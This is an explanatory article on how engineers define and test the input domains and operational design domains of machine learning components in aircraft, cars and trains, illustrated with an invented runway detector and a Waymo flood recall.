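# Defining and covering the input domains of machine learning components in safety-critical systems

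## What are the four kinds of input?

A machine learning component is a trained model together with the software that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs. Aviation texts call it an ML constituent. Engineers are developing such components for aircraft, cars and medical devices, where a wrong output can hurt people, so they need evidence that a component is safe before anyone relies on it. Much of this evidence comes from testing, but tests cover only the inputs that somebody chose, and a component in service will receive others. To judge a set of tests, engineers therefore need some description of the inputs the component could receive.

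Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) distinguish four kinds of input in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, a survey of methods for showing that machine learning is safe enough for its intended use. The four are everything the software accepts, the inputs to expect in normal operation, the inputs that arrive when another part of the system has failed, and the inputs that an attacker sends.

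### Training data, test data and untried inputs

A trained model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values, called parameters. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs the function on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and changes the parameters to reduce the error. A model that finds runways is trained on images with the runway's position already marked, without anyone writing rules for what a runway looks like.

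The examples thus take the place of the written specification used for ordinary software. But the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network for safety engineers, pointed out in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* that data encode requirements only implicitly. A customer or safety assessor can read a written specification line by line and object to it, but can't review ten thousand images that way.

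A low error on the training examples is weak evidence that a model will work on new inputs, because it may have fitted peculiarities of those examples. Developers therefore hold back some data, called test data, and use them to check how well the finished model performs on inputs that were not in its training data. Ashmore and colleagues call this a verification data set, while the Safety Critical Systems Club uses "test data" for the development team's own checks and "verification data" for checks independent of that team. Under either name, the data must not be used in training.

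Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a runway detector on synthetic aerial images. Of the initial 12,212 training images, they kept only the 7,868 (about 64%) that fell within the limits they had set on the aircraft's position and attitude during landing. They split these by runway: 6,410 images of 22 runways for training, and 1,458 images of 5 other runways for validation, the checks developers make during training. A random split would have put near-identical views of the same runway in both sets, and the model could have scored well by remembering runways. The synthetic images for the final test showed 79 further runways.

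Even a test with no failures supports only a statistical claim about inputs like those in the test data. If no test image came from a damaged camera, the result is a poor guide to how the component will handle images from one. With conventional software, an engineer can fill some of these gaps by reading the code, since each piece answers to a low-level requirement. The Safety Critical Systems Club noted that machine learning offers no such systematic decomposition. People accept these gaps in a phone, where an error can be harmless. Ashmore and colleagues give the example of an out-of-focus photo, which its owner deletes. In an aircraft two hundred feet above the ground, a system that misplaces the runway could endanger the crew.

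### An invented runway detector

In this invented example, a landing aircraft carries a forward-facing camera that delivers grey-scale images of 256 by 256 pixels. Each pixel is a whole number from 0 for black to 255 for white. A machine learning component takes one image at a time and returns the corners of a box around the runway, or an empty result when the image shows no runway. Other software then computes the aircraft's position from the box. This division of labour resembles the one that Dario and colleagues describe.

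### Everything the software accepts

The *input domain*, I, is the set of inputs that the model can accept. Ashmore and colleagues also define it through the software's input parameters. Their example is 256 × 256 × UINT8, a 256 by 256 square of unsigned 8-bit integers, which is also the format of the invented camera. Any array in this format belongs to I, whether it depicts a runway, a newspaper page or television static.

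The size of I follows by counting. One pixel can take 256 values. Two pixels can take 256 × 256 = 65,536 combinations, and every further pixel multiplies the count by 256 again. The image has 65,536 pixels in all, so the number of possible images is

256^65,536 = 2^524,288 ≈ 10^157,826.

Written out, that number has 157,827 digits.

Most of these arrays correspond to nothing a camera could see. The Safety Critical Systems Club illustrates the same gap with a much smaller input domain, from a classic data set relating the petal measurements of irises to their species. Software trained on this data accepts any petal length and any width. In nature the two measurements are correlated, and no iris has a very wide, very short petal. Such a petal is still in the input domain, but it would be unreasonable to expect the software to name a sensible species for it.

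The interface alone determines what belongs to I, so even small choices of format can change it. Floating-point arithmetic has a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. An unsigned 8-bit integer cannot represent NaN, because all 256 bit patterns stand for ordinary numbers. NaN is therefore outside I for the runway detector, but it would be inside if the detector took floating-point pixel values.

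A NaN (not a number) error can still arise after the interface. Suppose the preprocessing software subtracts the image's average brightness and divides by the standard deviation, a common way to even out exposure. An all-black frame is acceptable at the interface, but this step then produces zero divided by zero. Ashmore and colleagues mention that an attacker may craft inputs to cause a NaN error.

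### Operation, failure and attack

The *operational domain*, O, contains the inputs that developers may expect the model to receive in its intended use. For the runway detector, these are views of runways on approach, including any haze, rain or low sun that the intended use allows. Ashmore and colleagues also include images with a fly on the lens, because flies are part of the environment and one can settle on a lens when nothing is broken. O changes with the intended use. If the operator decides to land only by day, night images leave O but stay in I. Engineers record such decisions in an operational design domain, a written set of conditions with ranges.

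Ashmore and colleagues expect O to have far fewer dimensions, or quantities that can vary independently, than I. An arbitrary array has 65,536, one for each pixel. In Dario and colleagues' work, the view of a given runway in given light depends on only six, three for the aircraft's position and three for its attitude. Weather, time of day and the state of the tarmac add more, but the total is still far below 65,536. Camera noise complicates this count because it affects every pixel separately, but it changes each image only slightly.

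The *failure domain*, F, contains the inputs the model may receive when something else in the system has failed. A cracked camera lens belongs in F, unlike the fly, because Ashmore and colleagues use F for states of the system and O for effects of the environment.

The contents of F depend on the equipment around the component. If the camera runs a built-in test and the system withholds images when the test fails, those images never reach the model and drop out of F. Improving the camera's self-test can therefore shrink F without changing the model. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) treats this kind of protection as a requirement on the pre-processing or the wider architecture, which must assure that the component receives only inputs consistent with its defined input space.

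The *adversarial domain*, A, contains the inputs the model may receive during an attack. Ashmore and colleagues include both adversarial examples, in which a small change to an input causes a misclassification, and more general cyber-attacks. Someone attacking the runway detector might add a faint pattern to the image that shifts the box, or feed a recording into the camera cable. The extent of A depends on what the attacker knows, wants and can change, which engineers record in a threat model.

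### Overlaps, and the rest of I

O, F and A are all subsets of I, because the component accepts no array in the wrong format. They overlap, and most of I lies outside all three. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson call the spaces "different, but overlapping" in *Assuring ML*, the later journal version of the survey.

The kinds overlap because they are defined by how inputs come about, while the model receives only an array of numbers. At 256 by 256 pixels, a fly and a chipped lens may produce the same smudge. Dario and colleagues relied on this ambiguity when they degraded their test images with brightness changes, two types of blur, fog and noise. They used the same set of corruptions to represent both weather and lighting conditions and hardware defects.

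A fault can even produce a flawless image. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) uses the name *inlier* for data that result from an error in data management, such as a mix-up of units, but fall in the middle of the expected range. Kaakai and colleagues note that inliers are hard to tell from normal data. A frozen camera would cause the same problem for the runway detector in flight. It keeps sending the frame from three seconds ago, which is a sharp picture of a runway. That picture belongs to both O and F. The detector will put its box in the right place for the picture, but the computed position will be three seconds out of date.

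An attacker can also send an ordinary image, such as one from a recorded approach to another airport. The model may answer correctly for that image, so a test that scores one image at a time will count a success even though the aircraft is in danger. Subtler attacks also stay close to normal inputs. Dario and colleagues class adversarial attacks as a known source of errors on inputs that resemble the training data.

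A deliberately generous count shows how empty I is. Suppose that operation, faults and attacks could produce 10^30 distinct scenes, and that noise or tampering could move every pixel of each scene by up to 10 levels in either direction. Each pixel then has at most 21 possible values, so one scene yields at most 21^65,536, or about 10^86,653, images. All the scenes together yield at most about 10^86,683 images, which is less than one in 10^71,000 of the arrays in I.

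The count does not hold for causes that can produce any input. A broken sensor may fill the frame with random values, and an attacker who controls the camera cable may send any array. Taken literally, the definition of F or A then covers all of I. An engineer learns little from knowing that an input belongs to such a set, and the likelihood and consequences of particular inputs matter more.

### Four properties of data

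Besides the four sets, Ashmore and colleagues name four properties that training and test data should have. *Relevant* data match the behaviour wanted in the intended domain. For example, a collection of German road signs would not be relevant to a system that has to work on British roads. *Accurate* data reflect that domain despite sensor errors and labelling mistakes. Labels can be a matter of opinion. One labeller may call a person walking astride a bicycle a pedestrian, while another may call them a cyclist.

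The other two properties, *complete* and *balanced*, are easier to confuse. Completeness is about how samples are spread across the input domain and its subspaces, such as O, F and A. Balance is about how they are divided among the classes and features of the data set itself. Ashmore and colleagues call completeness an external perspective, which compares the data with the intended operational domain, and balance an internal one, which treats the data set as an abstract object.

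A test set for the runway detector can be balanced but incomplete, or complete but unbalanced. A set of 500 images with a runway and 500 without, all taken around midday, is balanced, but it is incomplete if the aircraft also lands at dusk. A set of 1,000 images can include every light and weather condition in the intended use and still be unbalanced if 950 of them show a runway. A useless component that always returns a box would be right about the presence of a runway in 95% of those images. Anyone with the labels can find the imbalance by counting, but finding the incompleteness requires knowing when the aircraft lands, which the data set does not contain.

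The survey uses "completeness" broadly, to include whether "suitable distributions and combinations of features are present". Its example of a failure is an image set in which the background correlates inappropriately with the type of animal. The runway detector would have the same problem if every image of a wet runway in its data were taken at night.

That definition includes two requirements: each relevant combination, such as a wet runway by day, should appear at least once, and conditions should appear about as often as they do in operation. Later aviation guidance calls the second requirement representativeness. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, lists "completeness/representativeness of data sets" among the matters for data management in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning (2024). A test set can meet the first requirement but not the second. If one landing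 in ten takes place at dusk but only one test image in a thousand shows dusk, the test set contains the condition but badly under-represents it.

### What the survey left open

Ashmore and colleagues closed their discussion of data with eleven open challenges. Three of them concern O, F and A, and the journal version repeats these unchanged:

- DM04: how to measure whether a data set is complete for O.
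- DM05: how to obtain samples that belong to F.
- DM06: how to measure whether a data set is complete for A.

The challenge for F is obtaining samples, whereas the other two challenges are about measurement. Ordinary flights supply many images for O, but there is no agreed way to measure how much of O they cover. For F, engineers can identify the failures that would affect the model's input by systematically reviewing the system architecture. Images of those failures are harder to obtain, because deliberately cracking a lens on a landing aircraft, for example, raises problems of cost, practicality and safety. Ashmore and colleagues expect that developers will have to generate most such images artificially, but they found no verifiable way to do so.

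For A, developers can test the model with known methods of generating adversarial examples and with inputs crafted to cause other misbehaviour. Ashmore and colleagues consider both checks useful but subject to "unknown unknowns", since a model may withstand every attack in the literature and still fail against a new one.

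## How are the inputs expected in operation written down?

O contains too many images to list, so engineers write down the conditions that produce them. For the invented runway detector, they might write that the aircraft lands between sunrise and sunset, with at least 3 km of visibility, on a descent path of 2.5 to 3.5 degrees. These conditions are the operational design domain, or ODD, and O consists of the images the camera would deliver under them. An assessor can review the ODD like any written specification. But it describes the world outside the aircraft, while the model receives only pixels, so two engineers who agree on the ODD can still disagree about whether a particular murky image belongs to O.

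### From the aircraft to the model

Aviation engineers have long written down operating conditions for whole aircraft, and Kaakai and colleagues start from this practice. They use "operational domain" for the specification of all foreseeable conditions in which a product must fulfil its missions. We call this the *system's operational domain* to distinguish it from O, which is a set of inputs to one model.

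When engineers design an aircraft, they break its requirements down and allocate them to functions, subsystems and individual items. Kaakai and colleagues allocate the operating conditions in the same way. Each part's ODD is the portion of the conditions in which it has to work. The machine learning component and the model inside it each have their own ODD. The model's ODD may be the same as the system's operational domain, smaller if the designers limit the model to what is feasible, or larger if they want a margin for robustness.

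The parameters in an ODD typically fall into three groups:

- *Environmental parameters* vary outside the aircraft. They include temperature, wind, rain and dust, and for a camera also brightness, contrast and blur.
- *Operational parameters* vary within the aircraft's own boundary, such as altitude, speed, pitch and roll.
- *System health parameters* state whether everything has to be in working order, or which wear and failures the system must tolerate.

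Each parameter gets a range of permitted values and, where relevant, a distribution of how often they occur. The ranges together form a box with one dimension per parameter. The ODD is often only part of that box, because some combinations of values can't occur or the designers don't want to allow them.

### A take-off example

Kaakai and colleagues illustrate the allocation with altitude and Mach number (the ratio of an aircraft's true airspeed to the local speed of sound). On a chart of the two, the conditions for the whole flight form an irregular hexagon. A component that works only during take-off needs a small region at the bottom of the hexagon.

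| ODD | Mach number | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Component, as specified | 0 to 0.4 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft |
| Component, as operated | 0 to 0.5 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft |
| Model | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 15,000 ft |

The first two rows differ because heavy aircraft, such as cargo aircraft, often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the designers meant to exclude cargo aircraft, the specification is right and operators must respect it. If they overlooked these aircraft, a requirement is missing, and the omission will be discovered in service.

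In the example, the model's range starts at sea level because the developers have too little take-off data from lower altitudes to train it. The component must still handle an airport at −500 ft, so its pre-processing has to detect the altitude and pass the task to another function instead of the model.

These differences change the test plan. A test at Mach 0.2 and −500 ft checks whether the component keeps that input from reaching the model, but it doesn't help estimate the model's accuracy. A test at Mach 0.45 and 5,000 ft won't appear in a plan that follows the specification, although cargo flights would produce that input.

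### Six categories of data

Kaakai and colleagues sort data into six categories according to their relation to an ODD. The examples below refer to the model's ODD.

| Category | Meaning | Take-off example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD and correct under the requirements | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter is at an end of its range | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Corner case | Parameters are at the ends of their ranges together | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
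| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft |
| Inlier | Inside the ODD only because of a data-handling error | Mach 0.35 at 2,000 ft, when the true altitude was 20,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD as written, but outside it if the ODD had included a missing parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, which gets the response meant for Mach 0.225 |

The novelty example depends on air temperature, which is not one of the two parameters. Sound travels faster in warm air, so an aircraft at a given true airspeed has a lower Mach number on a hot day. The model receives a number that looks ordinary and gives a response that is wrong for the actual conditions. The figures are only illustrative, since the air would have to be about 78% hotter in absolute terms for temperature alone to lower Mach 0.3 to Mach 0.225.

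A data point can fall into different categories under the model's ODD and the component's ODD. Mach 0.1 at 0 ft is an edge case for the model but nominal for the component, whose altitude range extends below sea level. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft is an outlier for the model and a corner case for the component. Testers who report a count of edge cases therefore have to state which ODD they used.

Some corners of the box are infeasible. Mach 0 at 15,000 ft is within both ranges, but the aircraft would have to be standing on a runway at that altitude, and no airport has a runway that high. Kaakai and colleagues exclude this corner from the ODD and treat it as an outlier.

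Their definition of a corner case is inconsistent. They first require "at least one" parameter to be at an extreme, but later require two or more for an infeasible corner. Under the first wording, every edge case is also a corner case, although they say the categories don't overlap for a given ODD. The second wording fits their examples better. They also place feasible corner cases at the vertices of the ODD, and at a vertex of a box-shaped ODD every parameter is at an extreme.

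"Two or more" parameters at extreme values means the same as "every" parameter at an extreme value when there are only two parameters, but the difference is large when there are ten. If each of the ten can be at its minimum, at its maximum or in between, there are 3^10 = 59,049 combinations. Of these, 59,048 have at least one extreme value, 59,028 have two or more, and 1,024 have all ten. A requirement to test "every corner case" could mean any of these last three sets.

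The categories also call for different kinds of test. Tests on nominal data check whether the model generalises to examples it did not train on. Tests on edge cases and feasible corner cases check whether it meets its requirements. Tests with outliers check whether the surrounding software keeps them from the model. To catch inliers, Kaakai and colleagues suggest checking the input against a dissimilar source. For the runway detector, a satellite position that disagrees with the camera could reveal an inlier. Novelty data are the hardest to plan for, because testers cannot vary a parameter they have not identified. The categories came from an industry committee's work and are supported so far by agreement among practitioners who have applied them to aviation projects, rather than by an experiment.

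### Taxonomies for road vehicles

Kaakai and colleagues call their method data-centric and contrast it with the scenario-based practice of the car industry. Car engineers start from a taxonomy, an ordered checklist of what a vehicle may meet, and choose the items and ranges that apply. They then combine these into scenarios, such as a cyclist pulling out in front of the vehicle in the rain. The international taxonomy is ISO 34503. BSI PAS 1883, a British specification from 2020, has three main categories: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. The German PEGASUS project used six layers, with separate ones for temporary changes to the road and for digital information.

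The practical difference is what counts as one test. In a data-centric plan for the runway detector, a test could be a single image taken 1 km from the runway in low sun, while in a scenario-based plan it could be a whole approach during which the sun comes out from behind a cloud. Testing a whole approach can reveal a box that jumps from frame to frame, which no single image can show. Single images are easier to count, which makes it easier to see which parts of the ODD lack data. A project can use both plans, since PAS 1883 is a list of conditions and contains little about the tests that follow.

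*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report by the vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA and its partners for the British Department for Transport, criticises how PAS 1883 classifies several items. PAS 1883 puts temporary road structures under scenery with permanent roads, although they keep changing during a deployment and testers can move traffic cones freely. It puts connectivity under environmental conditions, although people design and control it. It also lists the vehicle itself among the dynamic elements, and HORIBA MIRA objects that an ODD generally describes the conditions at the boundary of a system, not the system itself.

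### Does a tolerated fault belong in the ODD?

That objection conflicts with the system health parameters of Kaakai and colleagues. Suppose the runway detector's ODD allows up to two dead pixel columns in the camera. Images with one dead column are then expected inputs, so they belong to O. They also belong to F, because they reach the model only when the camera has partly failed.

HORIBA MIRA handles faults with a *minimum equipment list*, an idea that the safety standard UL 4600 took from aviation. The list contains the items that must be fault-free for the system to operate in a given mode. When an item fails, the system changes to a degraded mode, which may have a narrower ODD and fewer permitted manoeuvres.

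The choice affects the number of tests and the standard a component has to meet. Say the detector's ODD distinguishes four levels of light, five kinds of weather and three distances from the runway, which makes 60 combinations. If the camera's condition is added as a parameter with three values (intact, dead columns, worn lens coating), there are 180, and the detector has to reach its ordinary accuracy in all of them. With a minimum equipment list, the designers could keep the 60 combinations for an intact camera and permit the two faults only in clear daylight. This adds six combinations (two faults at three distances), for a total of 66.

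The shorter plan depends on the aircraft detecting the fault. If it doesn't, it will stay in normal mode and the detector may have to handle dead columns in heavy rain, a combination that nobody tested. The crew also lose the detector in bad weather whenever the aircraft does report a fault. Listing tolerated faults in the ODD requires more tests but avoids both problems, if the model can reach the required accuracy.

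Part of the disagreement disappears once engineers say which boundary they mean. A dead column in the camera is an internal state of the aircraft, because the camera is part of the aircraft. But the camera is outside the machine learning component, which receives the dead column with its input, just as it does fog. So when engineers allocate conditions from the aircraft down to the component, a health parameter of the aircraft can become an external condition for the component. If they label each test image with its cause, they can count the dead columns under O, under F or under both without losing track of them.

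### The place of deployment

An ODD describes the conditions a system was designed for, which may differ from those where it is deployed. HORIBA MIRA therefore adds a *target operating domain*, which describes the actual route or area of a deployment. In its example, a vehicle is designed for roundabouts with a radius of 4 to 25 m. The roundabouts on one route measure 4 to 15 m, so the larger ones don't matter for that deployment. If a survey of the route then finds a roundabout of 3.8 m, it lies in the target operating domain but outside the ODD, and somebody has to change the route or extend the design.

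The cargo aircraft at Mach 0.5 is the same kind of mismatch. The runway detector would have one if its ODD covered runways 30 to 60 m wide and an airline started flying to an airport with a runway 23 m wide.

HORIBA MIRA wants much of the whole-vehicle testing to take place on the deployment route, partly because so many tests are possible. A scenario with 20 parameters, each divided into ten steps, has 10^20 variants. Engineers can sample these, but HORIBA MIRA warns that cutting the number by a factor of billions is likely to lose some coverage. Testing on a known route rules out many variants. However, the evidence then applies only to that route, so a vehicle tested in Greenwich and Coventry could not go into service in Milton Keynes without new tests. A significant minority of HORIBA MIRA's survey respondents objected to a separate target operating domain, and some wanted to approve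 a vehicle once and deploy it anywhere. HORIBA MIRA considered that unrealistic for the foreseeable future.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo robotaxi came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove into the water. The incident appears in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), from the recall file of NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. According to recall documents quoted in KTRK's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), the vehicle "may slow but not stop" when it detects an impassable flooded lane on a faster road. NHTSA's letter to Waymo of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), gives the number of vehicles potentially affected as 3,791.

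Waymo's software could detect a flooded lane and slow down, but it did not reliably stop on faster roads. Tests on flooded side streets and dry main roads would have covered flooding and higher speeds separately, but not together.

The flood's category in Kaakai and colleagues' scheme depends on how Waymo had written its ODD. If the ODD had limits for rain and road speed but no parameter for standing water, the flood was novelty data, and the ODD needs such a parameter. If the ODD already excluded deep water, the flood was an outlier that the vehicle failed to keep out of, and the software would need to change rather than the ODD.

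Waymo first restricted where and when its cars drive. It tightened its weather-related constraints, updated its maps and limited access to areas where flash floods might occur, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). The full remedy was still under development in mid-May, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). Flash floods are a local hazard that a target operating domain for San Antonio should have included.

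In June Waymo reported that the software could let a vehicle enter a closed freeway construction zone, a further defect that NHTSA (2026) acknowledged in another letter. HORIBA MIRA did not want roadworks and other temporary structures grouped with permanent scenery.

### Deriving an ODD from recorded data

Experts who write an ODD by hand may forget combinations like these, and many of the links between parameters are hard to state in advance. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, therefore construct the ODD from recordings. Each recorded state of the system becomes a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, and the method places a bell-shaped function around it. The value of this function at a new state x shows how close x is to the recorded state x_i:

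α_i(x) = exp(−½ Σ_k ((x_k − x_ik) / w_ik)²)

Here k runs over the parameters and w_ik is the width of the bell in each direction. The widths depend on the distance to the nearest other recorded state, so the bells are wide where the recordings are dense and narrow around isolated points. A second formula combines all N bells into one score between 0 and 1, which Christensen and colleagues call the affinity:

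α(x) = 1 − (1 − α_1(x)) × (1 − α_2(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If some states are known to lie outside the ODD, the method shrinks the bells that contribute most there until the affinity falls below a chosen limit. Finally, it sets a threshold and counts every state with an affinity at or above it as inside. It uses recorded states not used in the construction to choose the threshold, so that at most a set share of future states like them, such as 10%, will wrongly fall outside.

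For example, a state one width away from a single recorded state has an affinity of about 0.61. With two recorded states at that distance, the affinity rises to 0.85. The threshold in one of the tests below was 0.9923, which takes six such states to reach.

Christensen and colleagues tried the method on simplified versions of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that is still in development. They used 622,110 recorded states for the part that advises on vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for the horizontal part. The true ODD of this system is known, so they could check the result on a million further points. More than 99% of the points that the method placed inside the ODD were actually inside it. For comparison, 79% of all the points checked were inside it in the vertical case and 74% in the horizontal case.

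However, the method missed much of the ODD. At the threshold for a 10% error, it recognised 59% of the points that truly belonged to the ODD in the vertical case and 46% in the horizontal case. The misses exceed 10% because that figure applies to states like the recorded ones, while the test points were spread more widely and the recordings didn't cover large parts of the true ODD.

A simpler way to enclose data is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. Christensen and colleagues removed a region from the vertical data and tested both methods on states from it. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of these states, and the bells accepted 4.2%. When the bells method also received points from the region as known exclusions, its rate fell to 0.55%. The new method thus helps most with gaps inside an ODD.

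This method cannot determine whether a recorded condition is safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the derived ODD includes dangerous states that occur in the recordings and excludes harmless ones that do not. The method also cannot identify a parameter that nobody recorded, so it would not have solved the temperature problem in the take-off example. Test data from the same recordings will cover the derived ODD almost automatically, because the recordings determined its shape. High coverage is therefore little evidence that the tests include the conditions the aircraft will meet, and engineers still need an independent description of those conditions for comparison.

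### Adding probabilities to the ODD

Christensen and colleagues remove duplicates before they build the ODD, so a state that occurred a thousand times affects its shape no more than one that occurred once. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, wants to keep the information about how often each state occurs. In his example, two people test a classifier that is right for 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%, while the other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. For the mix of cats and dogs in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%. A list of permitted animals isn't enough to determine which tester is right, because the answer depends on how common each animal is.

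Wiesbrock begins with an ontology, a structured description of the objects in an ODD, their properties and their relations. This divides all possible situations into classes, such as "snow, cold, curved track", and each class receives a probability. Since nobody could fill in the probabilities of all combinations by hand, the engineer enters only three simpler kinds of information:

- how often each value occurs by itself, for example how often it snows in a year;
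- which combinations are impossible, such as snow in hot weather;
- the rough form of other dependencies, such as a temperature that rises towards midday and falls again.

An algorithm then computes a joint distribution that keeps the individual frequencies and follows the stated dependencies as closely as possible. The engineer can also set how loosely a dependency holds.

Wiesbrock applies this to automatic train operation. A track consists of three to seven sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. High-speed lines tend to have long, gently curved sections, while urban lines have short, sharply curved ones. He adds weather, signals, level crossings, stations and forests, and draws random scenes from the model. Each draw first gives a class, such as "fast", and then exact values within it, such as 87 km/h.

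If test cases come from such a distribution, ordinary statistics gives the number required. To estimate a failure probability of about p to within a margin d, Wiesbrock uses

n ≥ (z / d)² × p,

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a component that fails about once in 1,000 cases, and a margin of 0.0005, this comes to about 15,400 test cases. With an ODD that contains only ranges, engineers could run the same number of tests, but they couldn't say which population the failure rate applies to.

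The weak point is the distribution. Some of the probabilities in the railway example are uniform for simplicity, and the behaviour of cars near a crossing does not depend on the train. Wiesbrock does not report testing a detector on the sampled scenes, and names a trial with a concrete AI system as the next step. The example shows that an engineer can build and sample such a model, but not that the model predicts how often a detector will fail in service.

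Wiesbrock also wants engineers to keep dividing the classes until the component is about equally likely to fail anywhere within a class, but he concedes that this is hardly possible to do systematically with realistic resources. The runway detector may therefore work on some images in a class such as "dusk, light rain, 1 to 2 km from the runway" and fail on others.

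## Can an input meet the written conditions and still be unfamiliar to the model?

Suppose the designers extend the runway detector's ODD to dusk, and one entry in the test plan reads "dusk, light rain, 3 degree glide path". Many different images fit this entry because it doesn't specify the airport, the distance, the clouds, the fields around the runway or the raindrops on the lens.

A model can also differ from people in which images it treats as similar. A simple way to measure the difference between two images is to subtract them pixel by pixel, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Making every pixel of a 256 by 256 image 10 grey levels brighter gives a distance of √(65,536 × 10²) = 2,560, although a person sees the same scene. Erasing a distant runway of 200 pixels by changing each by 60 levels removes the one object that matters, but the distance is only about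 849.

A trained model doesn't use this distance either. It computes internal features that nobody chose, and it can depend on details too small for any written condition to specify. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) notes that a runway several kilometres away may be less than ten pixels wide in the image. An error of more than two pixels in locating its corners can make the computed position wrong by hundreds of metres.

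### Starting from the model instead

In the two-page position paper *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue that safety engineers rely too much on human descriptions of the operating domain. Such descriptions work for conventional equipment because engineers design the parts for a given range, such as a temperature range, and a simple sensor can detect when conditions leave it. A machine learning component works on arrays of numbers, and the region where it performs well may not match any human category. For example, the model may easily handle fog that people find difficult. In their view, a tighter ODD and more test cases will at best close a few gaps, and may create false confidence.

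One of their examples is a picture of street art on a building, which an object detector labelled as a bus. Another is the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, where an automated car's software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The Tempe case supports their argument less well, because an engineer could have written down and tested "pedestrian pushing a bicycle" as a condition, while it is harder to imagine a list of conditions that would have included the street art.

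Ryan and McDermid would still use the human description to design the component. Engineers would then examine the trained model to find where it works, and cover the gaps with other parts of the system. They would retrain only if a gap was dangerous and nothing else dealt with it better, since retraining can again change where the model works. Ryan and McDermid are unsure whether this is feasible, and acknowledge that somebody would have to translate the findings back into real-world terms.

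That translation is hard to avoid. An assessor can question a 3 km visibility limit, and a crew can check it before an approach, but neither can readily do the same with a limit on the value of one neuron. Dario and colleagues call rules about neuron values opaque and uninformative for system safety, whereas engineers can verify rules about operating conditions. The written conditions are therefore still needed, even if Ryan and McDermid are right that such conditions describe the model's abilities poorly.

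Valentin and colleagues attempted part of the translation for a model that locates runway corners. The model divides each image into 256 patches and represents each with 384 numbers. They broke these representations down into combinations of 512 recurring patterns, using training images from two simulators and two satellite sources. They classed a pattern as content, such as a runway edge, if it behaved the same way across all four sources, and otherwise as style, such as haze or colour grading. The model's final step, which locates the corners, put almost all its weight on content.

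They then built a monitor that checks whether the model has found enough relevant patterns in an image. Using 34 of the 512 patterns, it gave a bad image a worse score than a good one in 96% of random pairs. However, the test images came from an artificial data set made for the purpose. Valentin and colleagues also consider a full explanation of such a model out of reach.

### Three boundaries in the input space

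Dario and colleagues describe the input space with three sets. The first contains all images that comply with the ODD. The second, the *in-distribution domain*, contains images that could have come from the same source as the training data. The third, the *model scope*, contains the images for which the model's output is correct. The term "model scope" comes from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022).

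Here is an image of each important kind for the runway detector, assuming that its training data contain no rain.

| ODD | Training distribution | Model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | Inside | Right | A clear midday approach with the box on the runway |
| Inside | Inside | Wrong | An equally clear approach with the box on a parallel taxiway |
| Inside | Outside | Right | Light rain at dusk, with the box on the runway |
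| Inside | Outside | Wrong | Light rain at dusk, with the box on a wet road |
| Outside | Outside | Right or wrong | Fog with 1 km of visibility |
| Outside | Inside | Right or wrong | A 4.5 degree approach, if the training data include such approaches |

The two images of rain at dusk meet the written conditions but are unfamiliar to the model. Dario and colleagues call such inputs *out-of-distribution threats*, whether or not the model handles them correctly. They call the taxiway image an *in-distribution error* and the fog image an *ODD violation*.

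The paper places the training distribution entirely inside the operational design domain (ODD), on the grounds that developers collect data to represent the ODD. The researchers' own data matched this assumption only after they removed images that violated the ODD's conditions. The paper also leaves out cases where the model is correct on images outside the ODD, because the system should not pass such images to the model.

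Engineers can set the boundary of the ODD by writing a number, but to set the boundary of the model scope they must first define a correct answer. Dario and colleagues count a predicted box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least 70% of the total area the two cover. Suppose the true box is 10 by 10 pixels and the model's box is the same size but two pixels too far left. They share 80 pixels and cover 120, which gives 67%. The image is therefore outside the model scope, though it would be inside under the more common limit of 50%. Under either limit, engineers can tell whether an image is in the model scope only if they know its correct answer.

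The edge of the training distribution is the least clear. Guérin and colleagues brightened small photographs in steps and found that a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and then 38%. After the first step, the images differ visibly from the training data, but the model still classifies 80% of them correctly, so any cut-off between familiar and unfamiliar images is a judgement. The researchers also point out that asking people to pick out the unfamiliar images doesn't solve this, because the model may misclassify different images from the ones people find difficult.

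### Few dimensions among many pixels

One way to define "familiar" precisely is by the shape that real images form in the space of all pixel values. As the aircraft descends, the pixels change together, and the images trace a curve through a space of 65,536 dimensions. If the aircraft's position and attitude can both vary, giving six variables in total, the images form a six-dimensional curved surface. Mathematicians call such a surface a *manifold* and its number of dimensions the *intrinsic dimension*.

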